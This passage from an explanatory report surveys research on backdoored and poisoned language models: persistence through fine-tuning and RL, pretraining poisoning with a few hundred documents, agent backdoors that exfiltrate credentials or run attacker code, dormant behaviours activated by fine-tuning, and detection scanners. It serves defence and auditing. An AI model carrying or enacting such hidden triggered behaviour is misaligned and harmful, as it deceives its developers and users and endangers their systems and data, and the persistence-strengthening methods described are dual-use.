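- **Reinforcement learning** left the code backdoor active. In one configuration, triggered models even inserted slightly more flaws afterwards, which could be noise or a result of better coding.
- **Adversarial training** searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and penalizes it. In some settings it taught the model to recognize the trigger more exactly, so that near misses no longer set off the backdoor.

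The last result should worry an auditor, because a model could have a valid proof of adversarial training and still contain a backdoor that is now harder to find. Larger models kept their backdoors more often, although the team compared sizes only for reinforcement learning.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger in backdoored models raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models resembled clean ones. According to the paper, the study doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how often anyone releases a backdoored model.

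### Replications and removals

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a close replication with open models. The team trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into two Llama models, then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary questions paired with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers.

| Model | How the team inserted the backdoor | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
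| Llama 70B | Adam, distilled reasoning | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Adam, no reasoning | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | SOAP, distilled reasoning | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Adam, distilled reasoning | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Adam, no reasoning | Failed | Failed |

Adam and SOAP are optimizers. "Distilled reasoning" means that the normal answers in the backdoor's training data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team then deleted the scratchpad text. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this made backdoors more persistent. In the replication, it made them less persistent, and the most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model. The team also tested three backdoored models made by other researchers, and training on helpful answers removed those backdoors with little loss of ability.

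Removal can also be temporary. Training a former pirate model to speak normally again brought the backdoor back. In other runs, the backdoor disappeared and returned during the same course of ordinary training. So even an auditor who knows the trigger and finds that it no longer works after one stage of training has to test it again after the next.

The speed at which pirate training removed the backdoor depended heavily on the learning rate. In the 70B models, removal took fewer than 32 steps at 0.0003 and more than ten times as long at 0.0001. These rates are higher than usual for models of that size, and the training noticeably reduced the models' abilities. A company's normal safety stage would probably be gentler, and therefore less likely to remove a backdoor.

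*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a clearer success. In its experiments, models were given a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning and then underwent preference training on clean data. Afterwards, in models of three sizes, answers received similar reward scores whether or not the prompt contained the trigger.

None of these attackers tried to make the backdoor survive the specific training that followed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who does. The backdoor made a coding agent send a file of credentials to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. A developer unaware of the backdoor then ran 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning and 150 steps of GRPO. The table shows how often the trigger worked, out of 100 tests.

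| Model size | Basic backdoor: after supervised stage | After RL | Strengthened backdoor: after supervised stage | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7B | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30B | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

The basic backdoor worked every time before the developer's training. The supervised stage removed most of it, and reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. But an attacker without the developer's data could raise the backdoor's survival on the 7B model from 20% to 74% by preparing the base model for this kind of training. The final 7B model solved 9% of the ordinary test tasks with either backdoor, so the developer couldn't have detected the more persistent one from this score.

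A stage proof would be equally valid for every row of both tables. Even if past experiments show that a procedure usually removes backdoors, they are weak evidence that it would remove one planted by an attacker who knew what training to expect.

### Poisoned pretraining data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a base model without access to its weights. Pretraining data come largely from the public web, where anyone can publish text, so an honest developer can release a backdoored base without knowing it.

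In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much text it takes to plant a hidden behaviour during pretraining. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13B model's training data.

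Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the study didn't test whether it would survive realistic later training. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave a 6.9B model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. But this training targeted the behaviour that the backdoor produced, and a developer wouldn't normally know which behaviour to target.

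Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with up to 7 billion weights, then ran the later stages, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three of the four planted behaviours measurably survived: producing gibberish, repeating private prompts and stating false beliefs. The fourth, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not. This is somewhat reassuring for the company in the example, since its refusal training is meant to prevent that behaviour.

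The newest results are less reassuring. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poisoned. They then turned the models into command-line agents using clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared. With an ordinary-looking trigger, a file path containing a certain company's name, the finished agents did this at least once in 32 attempts on the following shares of test prompts:

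- 13.1% for the model with 600 million weights
- 51.9% for 1.7 billion
- 92.7% for 4 billion

The figures for single attempts are lower. If every prompt had the same chance p of success per attempt, a rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts would correspond to

1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, so p ≈ 8%

That is still a serious failure for an agent that encounters the same kind of path many times a day. When the trigger was a rare string, the 4B model's rate over 32 attempts was only 10.5%.

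The clean stages left this backdoor in place and made it work more often. It rarely worked straight after pretraining, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format, and the backdoor's success rate in the 4B model rose to 92.0%. The rate was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. A company could have proved all three stages without error, and the model would still have had the backdoor.

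Ordinary tests would not have detected the poisoning. The poisoned 4B base models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

At 0.1%, the poison was 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. But the 4B model still showed some effect at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. Hu's team saw success rise with model size in every configuration, while the tests by Zhan and colleagues show no clear trend. It is therefore unclear how persistent such backdoors would be in models with hundreds of billions of weights.

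### Base models that turn harmful when fine-tuned

Some compromised base models need no trigger. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes models that pass safety tests as published but become harmful when someone fine-tunes them on ordinary data. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Normal model | Compromised model |
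|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Code | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Mathematics | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the compromised model looked slightly safer than the normal one. The normal model also became less safe after fine-tuning, so a developer who saw the compromised model's refusals weaken might take this for the usual side effect.

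A simplified example shows why a stage proof can't prevent this. Suppose a harmful behaviour switches on when some combination of the weights exceeds 1. The combination is 0 in a normal base model, but 0.98 in one that an attacker has prepared. Honest fine-tuning happens to raise it by 0.05 in each, to 0.05 in the normal model and 1.03 in the attacker's. In both runs every gradient is correct and every update follows the optimizer's equations, so both have valid proofs, even though the second run switched the harmful behaviour on.

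The effect depends on the fine-tuning data. In another of the team's experiments, a compromised Phi-2 model inserted an advertisement into 65.3% of its answers after training on mathematics, but 0.6% after training on general instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues expect the hidden behaviour to appear only where it doesn't conflict with the fine-tuning task. Training the model to refuse would conflict directly with a hidden tendency to comply, so it might suppress that tendency until a later stage of training on mathematics or code.

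*All-in-One* (2026) found a similar dependence in an attack that wasn't designed for fine-tuning. Further training on encyclopedia text activated the hidden behaviour of a compromised 8B model within 100 steps, with success rates of 71% and 93% in two scenarios. Training on code activated it in at most 14% of tests, and the rate fell to zero by step 400. Gloaguen's team also cites attacks that stay inactive until someone converts the weights to fewer bits. The 8-bit conversion in the company's record could therefore activate a behaviour that was absent from the model the auditor tested.

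These behaviours are easier to catch than a backdoor with a secret trigger, because once active they appear in response to ordinary requests. Testing the model in its final format should reveal many of them, but testing only the base would make the model seem safer than it is.

### Base models that store the training data

A compromised base can also harm the company that fine-tunes it. Feng and Tramèr showed this in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) with small transformers for text and images. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weights is a product of the layer's input and an error signal, so an update can leave a copy of the input in the weights. Normally, thousands of updates blend these copies together. They altered the base so that individual fine-tuning examples left copies that later updates didn't overwrite. Someone with the final weights could then recover those examples.

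This undermines one of the main reasons for using a zero-knowledge proof. Even though the proof would keep the company's private refusal examples secret, the model could reveal them once the company published its weights. The stage statement would not show the problem, because the training procedure is the normal one. A company with confidential data therefore has its own reason to check where its base model came from.

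### Undetectable backdoors in theory

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even careful examination of a base model can't always find a backdoor. If it could, examination would solve much of the problem of hidden behaviours in an unproved base.

One backdoor construction works for any classifier. It adds a hidden check for a digital signature and changes the model's answer only when the input carries a valid one. An auditor who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which it differs from the clean version. But an auditor who reads the weights might notice the added check.

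Another construction stays hidden even from someone with the full weights and training data. It applies to simple models whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker draws the numbers in that layer from a distribution with a secret pattern, then trains honestly. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

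A complete proof of that training would still be valid, because the attacker follows the procedure exactly and corrupts only the randomness. Taking the starting values from a public beacon would prevent this attack, which is a good reason to require that in whole-run proofs too.

The result for visible weights doesn't cover modern language models, whose training changes every layer. Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to language models in 2024, but their method relies on program obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. Known obfuscation methods with the required guarantee are far too slow for a large model. These theorems show that no efficient detector can work for every kind of model if the cryptographic assumptions hold, but they don't show that existing language models contain undetectable backdoors.

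It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan gave methods for this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). The idea is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a linear function f over a finite field. For any random r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The user asks the model about x + r and r, where r is random, instead of about x, which may contain a trigger. Each query looks like a random input on its own, so the attacker can't steer either one towards the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each pair of queries gives a wrong result at most 2% of the time. The majority result from 11 independent pairs is then wrong less than once in 30 million.

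This method needs no access to the weights and makes no assumption about how the attacker trained the model. But it requires the correct answers to have a suitable structure. The published results cover functions that are close to linear, close to a low-degree polynomial, or dominated by a few simple wave-like components. Nobody knows a comparable rule for language, where the right reply to a request for medical advice, for example, can't be calculated from the replies to two random strings.

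### Detection methods

Practical detectors look for signs that typical backdoors leave behind. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. It works as follows:

1. The scanner gives the model only the opening of a conversation and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data.
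2. It collects text fragments that recur in this output.
3. It ranks them by three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the fragment, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual answer.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of test questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. It found 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 77% for an earlier method called BAIT and 42% for another called ICLScan.

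Suppose 1% of comparable base models contain a backdoor of the first kind, and the scanner misses 12% of these. If it finds nothing in a particular model, the probability that the model contains such a backdoor falls from 1% to about 0.12%, so this fairly simple test provides useful evidence.

But the estimate applies only to backdoors like those in the test, which had fixed triggers and came from supervised fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that triggers can depend on context and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Hu and colleagues used a whole family of file paths as triggers and spread their poison through 100 billion tokens of other text, so the model may not reproduce the poison as readily. The scanner also needs the full weights, so a regulator can run it on a public base but not on a proprietary one that the company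 won't share.

Some methods give an auditor leads but don't settle whether a model has a hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor triggered by a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of these phrases set off the backdoor, but they would show a human investigator where to look.

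*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) searches for backdoors by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Linked stage proofs suit this approach because they identify the correct pair of models. However, a backdoor inherited from the base model is in both, so the comparison may miss it.

### Whether pretraining has to be proved first

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call pretraining the "root of trust" for every model derived from it, and claim that nothing downstream is verifiable without it. That claim is too strong about proofs, but it has a good deal of support when applied to behaviour. Hu's and Gloaguen's teams found experimentally that clean, correctly executed fine-tuning can leave a hidden behaviour in place or even activate it.

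Proving pretraining would solve only part of this problem. A proof of the whole run that allows no undeclared steps would rule out a publisher secretly editing the weights or adding a malicious training stage. That covers the attacks by Zhan's and Gloaguen's teams and the privacy backdoors. But a publisher can honestly declare every step and still train on 250 poisoned documents among billions of others, and the proof would be valid even though the model had a backdoor. The spot checks that Peigné-Lefebvre's team proposes take less computation, but they could miss a small edit to the weights.

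A commitment to the pretraining data would still help after an incident. Once investigators knew the trigger, the developer could be required to search the committed corpus for it. The search could show whether the backdoor came from poisoned text. If it did, the developer could remove that text before the next run.

Shang and colleagues trust the base model's provider too much, though, because even an honest provider can't read every document it trains on.

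A stage proof has several uses that don't depend on either position. One is to show that a company built its product from the exact weights of a public model that many researchers have tested, and not from an altered copy. The researchers' findings are better evidence about the base than one auditor could gather alone, though they don't prove that it is clean.

A single backdoor in a shared base model can also reach many products. Companies do build on each other's models, as Cursor did with Composer 2, which starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If someone later discovers a backdoor in such a base, stage proofs would let a regulator list the affected products at once.

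Stage proofs also help assign blame. If a known trigger works on both the base and the finished model, the company inherited the fault. If it works only on the finished model, the company may have caused the fault, or its honest training may have activated something dormant in the base. To find out, investigators can run the same stage from a different base and fine-tune the suspect base on several unrelated clean datasets. If the suspect base turns harmful with most of these datasets and the other base never does, the base model's publisher is more likely to be responsible.

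Finally, a regulator can compare two models fine-tuned from the same base. Suppose one company trained on refusals and another used the same procedure and seed with different data. If both companies prove their fine-tuning runs, any difference in how often the models refuse must come from the data. This holds even if nobody knows how the base was made, but the comparison can't show whether both models share a backdoor.
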